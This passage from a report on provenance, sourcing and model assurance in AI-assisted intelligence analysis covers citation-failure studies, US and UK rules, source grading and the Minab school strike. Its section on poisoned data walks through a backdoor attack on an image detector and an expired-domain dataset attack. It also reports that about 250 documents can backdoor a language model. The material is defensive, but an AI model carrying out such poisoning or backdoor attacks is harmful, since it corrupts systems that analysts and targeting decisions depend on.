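Developers have a standard vocabulary for such records in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the body that sets technical standards for the web. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an image file, a report or a set of network weights.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A satellite pass is an activity, and so is one run of the detector.
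- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. People, organisations and running software can all be agents.

Named links join data, processes and the parties responsible for them into a provenance graph. A detector run "used" an image, the box on the screen "was generated by" that run, and the imagery report "was derived from" the box. The software "acted on behalf of" the imagery unit, which keeps some responsibility for the result.

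For the vehicle at the wooded site, the record might contain these activities:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pass, 3 June | – | Raw image | Satellite operator |
| Image correction | Raw image | Corrected image | Ground-station software |
| Detector run | Corrected image, network weights (version 4.1) | Box, label "missile launcher", score 0.92 | Detector, for the imagery unit |
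| Image review | Corrected image, box and score | Imagery report | Imagery analyst |
| Reporting by another agency | Imagery report | Report 17, "probable launcher" | Liaison officer |
| Machine summary | Imagery report, forty other reports, prompt | One-page draft | Language model, for the all-source desk |
| Editing | One-page draft, three of the reports | Edited page | All-source analyst |
| Assessment | Edited page | Paragraph for the minister | All-source analyst |

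The links from report 17, one of the forty, lead back to the same detector run that the imagery report is based on.

The prompt fits W3C's definition of a plan, an entity that represents the steps an agent intends to take. It belongs in the record because an instruction such as "keep it short and leave out minor doubts" could explain why a caveat disappeared. The edited page is a revision of the machine draft. If the agency keeps both versions, a reviewer can tell whether the model or the analyst cut the clause about camouflaged vehicles. The officials who studied the 2002 Iraq dossier had to reconstruct this kind of edit history from minutes and drafts.

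The link "was derived from" is harder to record than the others. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but few people would say the finished picture was derived from it. The standard leaves each user to decide when a derivation exists. Software can automatically log that the language model received forty-one reports, but the log does not establish which of them shaped the sentence about the launcher.

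### One source or two?

Suppose that before any reports arrive, the analyst puts the probability of a launcher at the site at 20%. A report then mentions one. Such a report is five times as likely to appear if a launcher is there as if none is, and this figure is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A report that multiplies the odds by 5 raises them to 1.25, which is a probability of 1.25/2.25, or about 56%. A second report of the same strength, from an unconnected source, raises the odds to 6.25 and the probability to about 86%.

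Now suppose that the second author had simply read the first report and repeated it. The correct ratio for the second report takes the first one as given:

P(second report | launcher, first report) / P(second report | no launcher, first report)

An author who copies will write the same thing whether or not a launcher is there, so the copied report is equally likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that a launcher is there stays at 56%.

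| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Term on the UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.25 | 20% | Highly unlikely |
| One report | 1.25 | 56% | Likely |
| Two independent reports | 6.25 | 86% | Highly likely |
| Two reports from one source | 1.25 | 56% | Likely |

An analyst who mistakes a copy for an independent report gives the minister the wrong probability term. If four reports all repeat one source, treating them as independent gives 99.4%, or "almost certain". An opponent can exploit this with little effort by planting the same false story with several outlets.

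An analyst cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table from the reports alone, because the wording, the detector's score and its measured error rate can be the same in both cases. Software that looks for copied phrases can detect verbatim copying but misses paraphrases, and a language model paraphrases everything it condenses. Two honest witnesses may also happen to use the same words. The rows differ only in how the reports came about, so the analyst needs their provenance, either from a stored record or by telephoning the author.

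With a complete graph, a program can follow the "was derived from" links back from each report and count a shared ancestor once. It should also look for shared agents. If a second satellite photographs the site the next day and the same network flags the vehicle again, the two images are separate entities, but a network that mistook a timber lorry for a launcher the first time will probably do so again. The second alert is still evidence, but its likelihood ratio is less than 5. If the ratio were 2, the probability would rise from 56% to 71%.

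Often the analyst does not know whether a report is a copy. Suppose a genuine source reports a launcher half the time when one is there and a tenth of the time when none is, which again gives a ratio of 5. A copying author always repeats the first report. If the analyst began by thinking copying and independence equally likely, the probability of seeing both reports is

with a launcher: ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.5 = 0.375

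without a launcher: ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.1 = 0.055

The combined ratio is about 6.8 and the probability of a launcher is 63%, much closer to 56% than to 86%. A copy is more likely to turn up than an independent confirmation, so a matching report is itself some evidence of copying. Doubt about a report's origin can therefore remove most of its value as evidence.

The graph can prove that two reports share a source, but not that they are independent. If the liaison officer heard about the launcher in an unrecorded conversation, report 17 would still look independent.

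### Hashes and signatures

Cryptography can reveal if someone alters the image or the record to mislead the analyst. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single pixel of the satellite image gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the record includes the image's hash, an analyst can recalculate it years later to confirm that the archived image is unchanged.

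An intruder who can replace the image can perhaps replace the hash as well. A digital signature prevents this, using a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have:

1. The ground station calculates the hash of the image together with its record.
2. It combines the hash with its private key to produce the signature.
3. The analyst's software recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

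A certificate from an authority that the agency already trusts ties the public key to the ground station.

If the signature check succeeds, the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. This establishes the file's origin and integrity, but people sometimes think it proves more. A photograph of an inflatable launcher can carry a valid signature and still be mistaken for a photograph of a real one. If a clerk types the wrong date before signing, the signature is still valid, and a thief who steals the key can sign anything.

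Ordinary processing also changes the hash. When software corrects the raw image for haze, the result no longer matches the signature on the original, so the correction step needs its own signed entry containing the hashes of both images. A chain of such entries lets a checker trace the minister's paragraph back to the satellite, but one unrecorded step breaks the chain.

A hash of the weights can also identify which version of the network drew the box, which matters because retraining makes old error rates obsolete. An agency that uses a language model on a supplier's computers usually cannot calculate this hash and has to record the supplier's version name instead. It should also store the model's output, because a language model that picks tokens at random may never produce the same page twice, whereas running the detector again on the same image will give 0.92 again, apart from tiny rounding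 differences.

### Content Credentials

Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have built signatures of this kind into a shared format called Content Credentials. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners, describes the format as cryptographically signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. A camera can attach the metadata when it takes a picture, and editing software can add to it on export. The coalition behind the specification has more than 200 members, including Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC.

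The agencies state that the metadata cannot establish whether content is "true". It contains claims whose signer can be verified, and the reader still has to decide whether to believe that signer.

The metadata is also easy to lose, since anyone can strip it from a file and a screenshot never contains it. A more robust version, Durable Content Credentials, adds two ways of finding the record again. A watermark hides a signal in the picture, and a fingerprint is a compact description of the picture that software can match against a database. According to the NSA, recent experiments recovered credentials even from printed copies of images.

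Missing credentials are weak evidence of forgery, because the system is voluntary and people have good reasons to leave information out. An informant who photographs a launcher with a phone, for example, will want to remove anything that identifies the phone. The agencies advise against automatically distrusting material without credentials, though they expect the public may start to do so as credentials spread. That habit would harm an intelligence agency, because some of its best pictures will come from people who cannot safely sign them.

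Defence users can check credentials on an isolated network by copying the certificates onto it. Looking up a fingerprint would presumably also require a copy of the database. Provenance tracking is least mature for text, because a paragraph pasted into another document loses the original file's metadata. Agencies still depend on report numbers and citations for written reports.

### Retrieval with citations

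Signatures can prove which forty-one reports went into the language model and which page came out. To connect individual sentences to individual reports, developers use retrieval with citations, also known as retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software cuts the reports into passages and labels each with its report number.
2. The analyst asks a question, and a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it. The program may compare words, or numerical vectors that represent meaning.
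3. The software puts the best passages into the prompt, with their labels.
4. The model writes an answer and adds a label after each sentence to show where the information came from.

The model generates the labels the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the passage a label refers to may not support the sentence before the label.

The quality of a summary depends on the search used to find its sources. The Next Wave (2025), the NSA's research journal, describes tests with 120 questions on a collection of about 11 million web pages. A language model rated summaries based on vector search better for 56 questions and those based on keyword search better for 22, with 42 ties.

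The same researchers built a prototype that let analysts question a large set of documents. It did well when one document contained the answer, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver, but poorly when asked to list every product mentioned in the whole collection. If one batch of passages linked person A to person B and another linked B to C, the model could miss the connection between A and C. Counting how many separate sources saw a launcher also requires searching the whole collection, and the answer may depend on this kind of chain.

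A second prototype checks a summary after the model has written it. The software extracts the assertions from the source documents and the summary, converts each into a vector and looks for close matches. It marks direct matches in green, matches in meaning in purple, and unattributed assertions in yellow. The design suits a busy analyst, who can start with the yellow assertions, but the green and purple ones need reading too, because "a launcher was at the site" and "no launcher was at the site" may have similar vectors.

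### How often citations fail

#### Does the source exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave as sources. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% neither worked nor had a copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

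Models can remove most dead web addresses from their own answers if they have a program to test them. Rao and colleagues gave such a program to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the share of dead addresses fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were dead.

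The problem hardly arises for a closed collection such as the forty-one reports, because a few lines of code can check each label against the list of reports and reject any that is not on it.

#### Does it support the sentence?

Citations more often fail because the page doesn't support the claim than because the link is broken or the page is off topic. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations, using a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Newer models sometimes did worse. The share of supported claims fell from 77% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% with Opus 4.6, and from 59%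 with GPT-5.2 to 48% with GPT-5.4.

The share of citations that supported their claims also fell as the models did more research. The table gives that share for each limit on searches and other tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of the links worked and were on topic, so an analyst who clicks on a few to see whether they look right would not notice a problem.

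The true figures are probably somewhat better, because the scoring was strict. The software compared each claim with one source at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. More searching presumably produces more such sentences, which may explain part of the decline. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not the model meant it to cover them. Even so, the gap between how often sources look relevant and how often they support the claim is too large for scoring alone to explain. Onweller and colleagues did not test closed document collections, so an agency would have to measure the rate on its own reports.

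#### Where does the support get lost?

Research systems often split the work between several language-model programs. One searches, another takes notes and a third, the orchestrator, writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They checked sentences from three such systems against what each program had received, and sorted the mistakes into four types:

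- a hallucination, which the input does not fully support
- reliance on input that had no citation
- a supported sentence with no citation of its own
- a sentence whose citations cover only part of its support.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. So most of its errors were in statements that had some basis in the material but that a reader could not have traced to their source.

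Programs that summarised one document at a time made mistakes far less often than those that merged several. In a system called MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano summarised single documents and made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences. In AI-Q, the program that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The two systems differ in other ways, but GPT-5 nano did strikingly well on the simpler task for such a small model. An all-source desk could apply this by having the model summarise each report separately and having people focus on checking the step that merges the summaries.

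Two simple changes to AI-Q produced a 5% increase in the share of claims supported by their citations. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the original sources instead of another program's notes. Their automatic checks agreed with human judges on only 76% of 50 sentences.

#### Did the model use it?

A source can support a sentence without having influenced it. The model might have written that the site lies near a railway because it learned this in training, then cited report 12 because that report also mentions a railway. The method of Hirsch and colleagues finds passages that support a sentence, but it does not identify what caused the model to write it.

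A more direct test is to remove report 12 and run the model again. If the sentence about the railway disappears in most runs, the report probably mattered. If it remains, the model may have relied on another report or on its training. If two reports both contain the fact, each can look irrelevant when removed alone, so the tester must also remove them together. Forty reports make 780 pairs, and running the model several times for each pair would take too long for routine work, but it is feasible for the two or three sentences on which an assessment depends.

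### What US rules require

US intelligence agencies had detailed sourcing rules before they had language models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 206 in January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index, *Intelligence Community Directives*. The directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever an analytic product cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The endnote must identify the originator, the date and the document precisely enough for a reader with access to find it.

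Several provisions are relevant to false corroboration. An endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. In the launcher case, the analyst would therefore cite the imagery report rather than report 17. The product must also describe factors that affect a source's quality, such as its access, possible bias and the age of its information. ODNI strongly encourages a summary statement on the sources as a whole, including which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting", a separate judgement from whether any one source deserves trust.

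The directive requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year, and gives a chat transcript as an example. A conversation with a language model fits that description well, though the example presumably referred to chats between people.

In a crisis, an agency may issue a product first and add the full sourcing within 30 days. That is a long time in a campaign like the one against Iran in 2026, when Maven helped the US military strike hundreds of targets a day.

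#### Citing an AI system

A newer rule, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, covers public, commercial and open-source information and includes instructions for citing classification models and generative AI. According to Federal News Network, ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 to replace a non-public 2017 version. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to intelligence practice, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so readers need enough detail to judge how far to rely on it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's checklist, lists the main items as the tool's name, its performance (for example precision and recall), the origin of its training data, and the model version and settings. A sample citation from the software company Babel Street also reproduces the user's prompt, including its request for "a formal tone".

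For a commercial satellite image of the wooded site, the endnote might read: "Vehicle detector, version 4.1, trained on commercial images from desert regions. Recall 90%; estimated precision in this region 15%. Score for this vehicle 0.92; alert threshold 0.50." A reader could then see that a score of 0.92 does not mean a 92% chance of a launcher. In *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* (GovCIO Media & Research), ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen says that analysts who use scores or judgements from AI should be able to cite them and "how they were determined".

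Under the standard, if the company that supplies information did not create it, the citation should also identify the original owner and any changes made along the way. Two companies may both report unusual lorry traffic near the site because they bought the same phone-location data. Citing only those companies would make one data set look like two.

The standard does not cover imagery from government satellites, and Directive 206 has no specific fields for a detector's error rate. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of Directive 505, covers part of this gap by requiring agencies to register their models and maintain traceability between inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. These rules may change, since ODNI's official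 list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, says all such policies are under review.

### Sources that readers cannot see

An agency often cannot show readers its record of sources, because naming the intercept or informant behind a report could end the agency's access or get the informant killed. Directive 206 therefore lets agencies change or remove sourcing details in copies with a lower classification, and requires them to remove all sourcing information before public release.

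This brings back the problem of the two reports. An allied government might receive one report from each of two US agencies, both with the source removed, and have no way to tell that the same informant is behind them. Someone with access to both records can check and pass on only the result, for example "these reports have separate origins" or "both reports rest on one source". The reader has to take this result on trust, but whether the reports share a source is the part of the provenance that changes the probability from 56% to 86%.

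US agencies have an unclassified type of document identifier that can stay in a citation after all other source details have been removed. If two reports cite the same identifier, a foreign reader can tell that they share a source without learning what it is. But each identifier belongs to a document, so if one informant spoke to two case officers who each wrote a report, the identifiers will differ.

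Language models also complicate classification. Under Directive 505, if a model could plausibly reveal secret data it has had access to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. A harmless summary of press articles might then be classified too highly to send to the people who need it, because the agency once trained the model on intercepts.

### Knowledge stored in the weights

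Some of what a language model writes does not come from any document it was given. Suppose the draft summary says that launchers of this type usually travel with two support vehicles, but none of the forty-one reports mentions this. The model may have learned it from hundreds of web pages during training, which does not record which page a fact came from. Researchers can estimate which training documents most affected an answer, but the estimates are approximate and require access to the weights and training data, which commercial suppliers rarely give.

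The detector has the same limitation. Its record can list every training picture, but no one can identify which pictures produced the 0.92.

Asking the model for a source afterwards does not show where its statement came from. The model may find a page that agrees with the statement, and that page could be useful evidence. But the page might also draw on the same old assessment as one of the forty reports, and the analyst would again be counting one source twice.

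Retrieval reduces the model's reliance on its training but does not eliminate it, and a statement drawn from training may well be correct. The provenance record for the sentence about support vehicles can contain only the model, its version, the prompt and the date. The analyst then has to either find a supporting document and assess it like any other source, or remove the sentence.

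## Trusted data sources and accredited models

A provenance record lets an analyst check an output after the model produces it. Agencies also do some checking in advance by grading their sources, limiting the data a model can use and approving the model for a particular job. A busy analyst can then start by assuming that the inputs and software are sound, but the safety of that assumption depends on what the agency checked and how long ago.

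### Grading the source and the information

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's intelligence staff devised a two-part code for raw reports, and NATO still uses it. An officer rates the source of each report with a letter and the information with a number. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) lists the labels that the US Army and NATO used at the time.

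| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

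The letter is an estimate of how often the source's reports turn out to be true, based mainly on past experience. The number is an estimate of how probable this particular report is, given everything else the officer knows. A new informant gets F6 for a report that nobody can compare with earlier information. F and 6 mean that the officer cannot yet judge the source or the report, so the report may still be true.

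Army manuals told officers to judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's accuracy (the number) separately, since a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true, but officers mostly didn't. Samet describes an Army field exercise from the 1960s in which fewer than half of the reports carried any grade. Of those that did, 87% had matching grades such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. A grade given to three-quarters of graded reports does little to help a reader choose between them. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer on 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers, and giving them a flow chart of simple questions did not help.

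Samet then tested 37 Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. Only about a quarter treated reliability and credibility as independent. Each captain converted grades into probabilities fairly consistently across two sessions two weeks apart, but one captain's figures could differ greatly from another's. Samet had already excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent, so the spread among ordinary users was probably wider.

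Linking the two grades, as some captains did, makes sense if the number is supposed to reflect all the available information, since that includes the source's record. But a reader who sees B2 and then raises the estimate once for the 2 and again for the B counts that record twice, which is the same mistake as treating a copied report as an independent one. Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single figure for how likely the report is to be true. This would avoid the double counting but hide how much of the figure came from the source's reputation.

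Later research has not resolved the problems with the code. In 2023, David Mandel and colleagues asked analysts to judge the same graded information twice, and found that their answers were less stable when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people without that training. Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the two scales, which are meant to be a common language.

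Having several people grade each source may make the grades more reliable. In *Better Together*, which studied a related task, 15 people scored 64 analytical reports against US standards of reasoning. Individual scores were unreliable even after training, but the reliability of averaged scores was good to excellent, and the paper recommends groups of at least three. No agency can spare three people to grade every incoming report, but it could do so for the two or three sources on which an assessment depends.

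#### Can a neural network have a grade?

An agency could grade the launcher detector as a source, but the letter is useful only with a statement of where it applies. The detector's 15% precision in the region of 10,000 tiles suggests a D or an E, while its 99% precision on a test set where half the tiles contain launchers suggests an A. A retrained version has no record of its own, so it should arguably start again at F.

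A single grade is even less suitable for a machine-written summary, because one sentence may combine an A1 intercept with an E5 rumour. It would be better to give the language model the grade of each report and have the software print that grade beside each citation. Analysts should also check where reports came from before awarding a 1. For example, Report 17 repeats the detector's alert, so it does not count as confirmation.

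### Vetted collections and expert labels

An agency can restrict a language model's search program to a vetted collection, so that only reports an officer has accepted reach the prompt. This keeps out a great deal of unreliable material and makes deception harder, because an opponent has to get a false story past a person. The model can still draw on what it learned in training.

For a detector, most of the vetting goes into the labels. In 2024, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the government, announced a data-labelling programme worth up to $708 million. Labellers need training to tell a launcher from a fuel tanker from directly above. Project Maven's first volunteers labelled video inconsistently because they lacked such training.

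Several labellers are better than one, up to a point. Suppose three experts each mislabel 10% of vehicles and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. But experts who learned from the same handbook may share its gaps, much as the networks in an ensemble share the gaps in their training images. If the experts all choose the same wrong label, their agreement makes it look especially trustworthy.

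Commercial suppliers also sell labelled images, often described as verified, but this is a sales claim until the buyer has checked it. Suppose a supplier promises that 99% of its labels are right. The agency's own experts relabel 300 vehicles chosen at random and find nine errors, or 3%. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 5.6%, so the promise is very probably false. The check takes a few days of expert time. The agency should also ask when and where the satellites took the pictures.

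ODNI's Directive 505 gives US agencies some support in asking such questions. It requires minimum standards for documenting the data used to train any AI they develop, buy or use. The standards must cover at least synthetic data, altered copies of real data and values filled in for missing data.

### Poisoned data

An opponent may try to corrupt the data before the agency vets it. In data poisoning, an attacker changes some of the examples from which a model learns. A particularly awkward form is the backdoor:

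1. The attacker adds a small mark, such as a pattern of white stripes, to some training pictures of launchers and labels them "timber lorry".
2. The network learns from the honest pictures to recognise launchers, and from the altered ones that striped vehicles are lorries.
3. Testers measure its hit rate on ordinary pictures, none of which has the stripes, and find nothing wrong.
4. The opponent paints stripes on its real launchers.

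The detector can therefore have an accurate and excellent test record but still miss the launchers that matter. The attacker creates this weakness and knows exactly how to trigger it, whereas the netting and decoys discussed earlier exploit weaknesses that the network already has.

Spot checks can easily miss poisoned training data. If 100 of 20,000 training pictures are poisoned, a reviewer who looks at 200 random pictures has a 37% chance of seeing no poisoned ones (0.995^200). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would need to look at about 600, and might still not recognise a poisoned picture.

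Language models may be more exposed, because developers train them on far more text than anyone can read. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them, which suggests that developers should not rely on clean data to dilute a few malicious documents. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and a subtler one might need more documents.

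An attacker can also plant a false report in the collection that the model searches, which takes effect immediately and requires no change to the model's weights. Vetting the collection is a reasonable defence against this.

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on securing AI data, covering the data supply chain, malicious changes and drift. The agencies recommend using reliable sources, tracking where data came from, controlling who can change it, and using hashes and signatures to detect alterations. They also describe an attack on datasets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of containing the pictures. An attacker buys a lapsed domain and puts new pictures at the old addresses, so developers who later download the dataset get pictures its curators didn't approve. Comparing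 hashes defeats this attack, provided the curators recorded hashes of the originals.

If data is poisoned before it is hashed, the hash will still match, so agencies also need people to attack their models. Directive 505 permits staff to use malicious techniques against an agency's AI, for example in testing, if the agency's chief AI officer approves in advance. The European Defence Agency's trustworthiness annex includes commercial and open-source tools for testing how well a system withstands attack.

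### Model cards, test records and assurance cases

Once the data are in order, the agency needs evidence about the model. The shortest form is a model card, a standard description that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It has headings for the version, the intended use, the conditions that affect performance, the training and test data, the results and the known limits. For the launcher detector it might read:

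"Version 4.1 marks possible missile launchers in commercial satellite images for an analyst to check. It was trained on images of desert regions and finds 90% of launchers in similar images. It has not been tested on snow, camouflaged vehicles or decoys. Its coordinates must be reviewed before they are sent to a weapon."

The statements about what nobody has tested are the most useful part, and the supplier has the least reason to write them.

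A test record contains the evidence behind the card, including which images the testers used, who labelled them, the alert threshold, the date, and the hits and false alarms in each set of conditions. With these counts, an analyst can recalculate the precision for another region, which isn't possible from the card's headline figure of 90% alone.

An assurance case is an argument that the system is good enough for a stated use. Its authors begin with one claim, divide it into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. For the detector, the main claim might be that version 4.1 is good enough to choose which tiles an analyst examines first in this region until the end of the year. It could rest on four others:

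- The detector finds at least 80% of launchers. In testing it found 180 of 200, with a 95% interval of 85% to 93%.
- Analysts can handle the alerts. The detector raises about 118 for every 10,000 tiles.
- Conditions in the region resemble those in the test. Engineers compared the sensor, season and terrain.
- Someone will notice if performance falls. Each month an analyst examines 300 random tiles by hand.

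Writing the argument out like this lets readers find two problems that a model card would have hidden. If the 200 test images show only ten different launchers, the interval may widen to 69–97%, and the evidence no longer supports the 80% claim. The monthly check is worse, because with 20 launchers in 10,000 tiles, 300 random tiles contain an average of 0.6 launchers. If the detector stopped finding launchers altogether, the check would usually miss it.

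But the people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and they can find evidence for almost anything. This happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, which specialists had been paid to write, was full of errors and that a general belief that the Nimrod was safe had undermined the work. An assurance case needs a reviewer whose job is to find its flaws, preferably someone who does not answer to the project's manager.

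### British, European and American requirements

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to all British defence projects that include AI. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Defence organisations appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The Defence AI Centre helps to manage the policy and coordinates training requirements for people in AI roles. By the time it published JSP 936, the ministry had circulated early versions of a model card template, sets of assurance questions and a framework for managing ethical risk.

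The cover note describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The ministry tells teams that cannot yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. It also declines to list compliant systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. That is sensible, but it means that an analyst can't look up whether the launcher detector complies, and someone has to read its papers to find out.

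The European Defence Agency's annex, written by a working group, offers example frameworks and tools. Its main proposal is a ten-level process that runs from basic research at level 0 to monitoring at level 9, with a review at the end of each level. Early experiments may use small samples or synthetic data and even "dirty code", but developers should version the code, models and datasets from the start. By level 3, the product requirements include the ability to express uncertainty. This is a good stage to require it, because a detector designed without that ability is difficult to fix just before delivery. The annex also notes that the possible situations are infinite, and advises developers to group them into scenarios and assess the risk from those they have left out.

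Directive 505 requires each US intelligence agency to have a process for deciding whether to accept a given AI, and to make sure the AI suits the particular use, even if another agency has already approved it. Agencies must audit their AI periodically and test for unexpected changes in performance, though each decides how often. If an agency expects a change to its AI that could seriously harm another agency's work, it must give at least 30 days' notice.

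| | Main method | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Named senior officers, compulsory and recommended steps, assurance questions | Teams that fall short plan a route to compliance |
| European Defence Agency annex | Ten development levels, each ending in a review | Offered as an example framework |
| Directive 505 | Model registry, approval for each use, audits and repeated tests | Agencies can waive minimum risk practices, but must normally report this within three days |

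Directive 505 also largely exempts AI that is free to the public, if an agency uses it unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who pastes press articles into a free chatbot may therefore be using a tool that nobody in the agency has evaluated, even though the agency evaluates everything it buys.

#### What "accredited" covers

Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that a system may be used for a given purpose. In most defence organisations the word has long referred to computer security. A system accredited for a secret network has passed checks on access and encryption, but those checks do not show whether it can recognise a launcher. Under Directive 505, agencies consult their chief AI officers during accreditation when compliance requires it, which at least involves someone who understands models.

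Schemes for assessing the models themselves are newer. In 2024, NGA announced a pilot to accredit AI models that analyse imagery and maps, using a standard evaluation method. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work in 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI. The NGA scheme is closer to what the launcher case requires, because an imagery agency can assemble test images that no supplier has seen.

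Any such approval covers one version of the model under stated conditions. Retraining the detector produces a new version that the approval doesn't cover, and images from a new satellite may fall outside the stated conditions. Under the Pentagon's 30-day adoption rule, a language model would come into use before a three-month review was finished. Agencies could partly solve this by keeping a permanent test set, testing each new version on it within a day, and reserving the slower assurance case for uses where a mistake could kill someone.

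### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that an initial US military investigation found American forces were probably responsible, and that the officials who prepared the targets appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

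The building was once part of a military base. Just Security reports that it was separated sometime between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly created the coordinates from that data without checking it against current imagery.

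This was a trusted source by ordinary standards, since it came from the government's own military intelligence agency and the entry had been reviewed more than once. But these repeated approvals had not updated the information. In a letter to the defense secretary, Democratic senator Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, and says that the school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

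*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Cohen for CNN, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the database that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike. If that account is right, the data's age was recorded and flagged, but people with authority overrode the warning.

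The official position is less definite. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. President Trump has said he doubts it was an American missile. In a letter of 8 October, the Office of Representative Crow (2026) noted that the department had neither publicly acknowledged responsibility nor released its findings.

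AI's role in this strike is also unsettled. Although the military used AI to help identify targets in the campaign, Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* notes that the internal inquiry, as reported by the New York Times, denied that the technology caused the misidentification. Without the published findings, the case provides firm evidence about old data but only weak evidence about neural networks.

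The case is still relevant to such models, because a model that takes its facts from a database also takes the outdated ones. Suppose a language model had searched the target database and written, with a correct citation, that the building belonged to a naval base. The model would have passed every check, because its source was official, its summary was faithful and its repeated answers were consistent.

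#### How fast a vetted list decays

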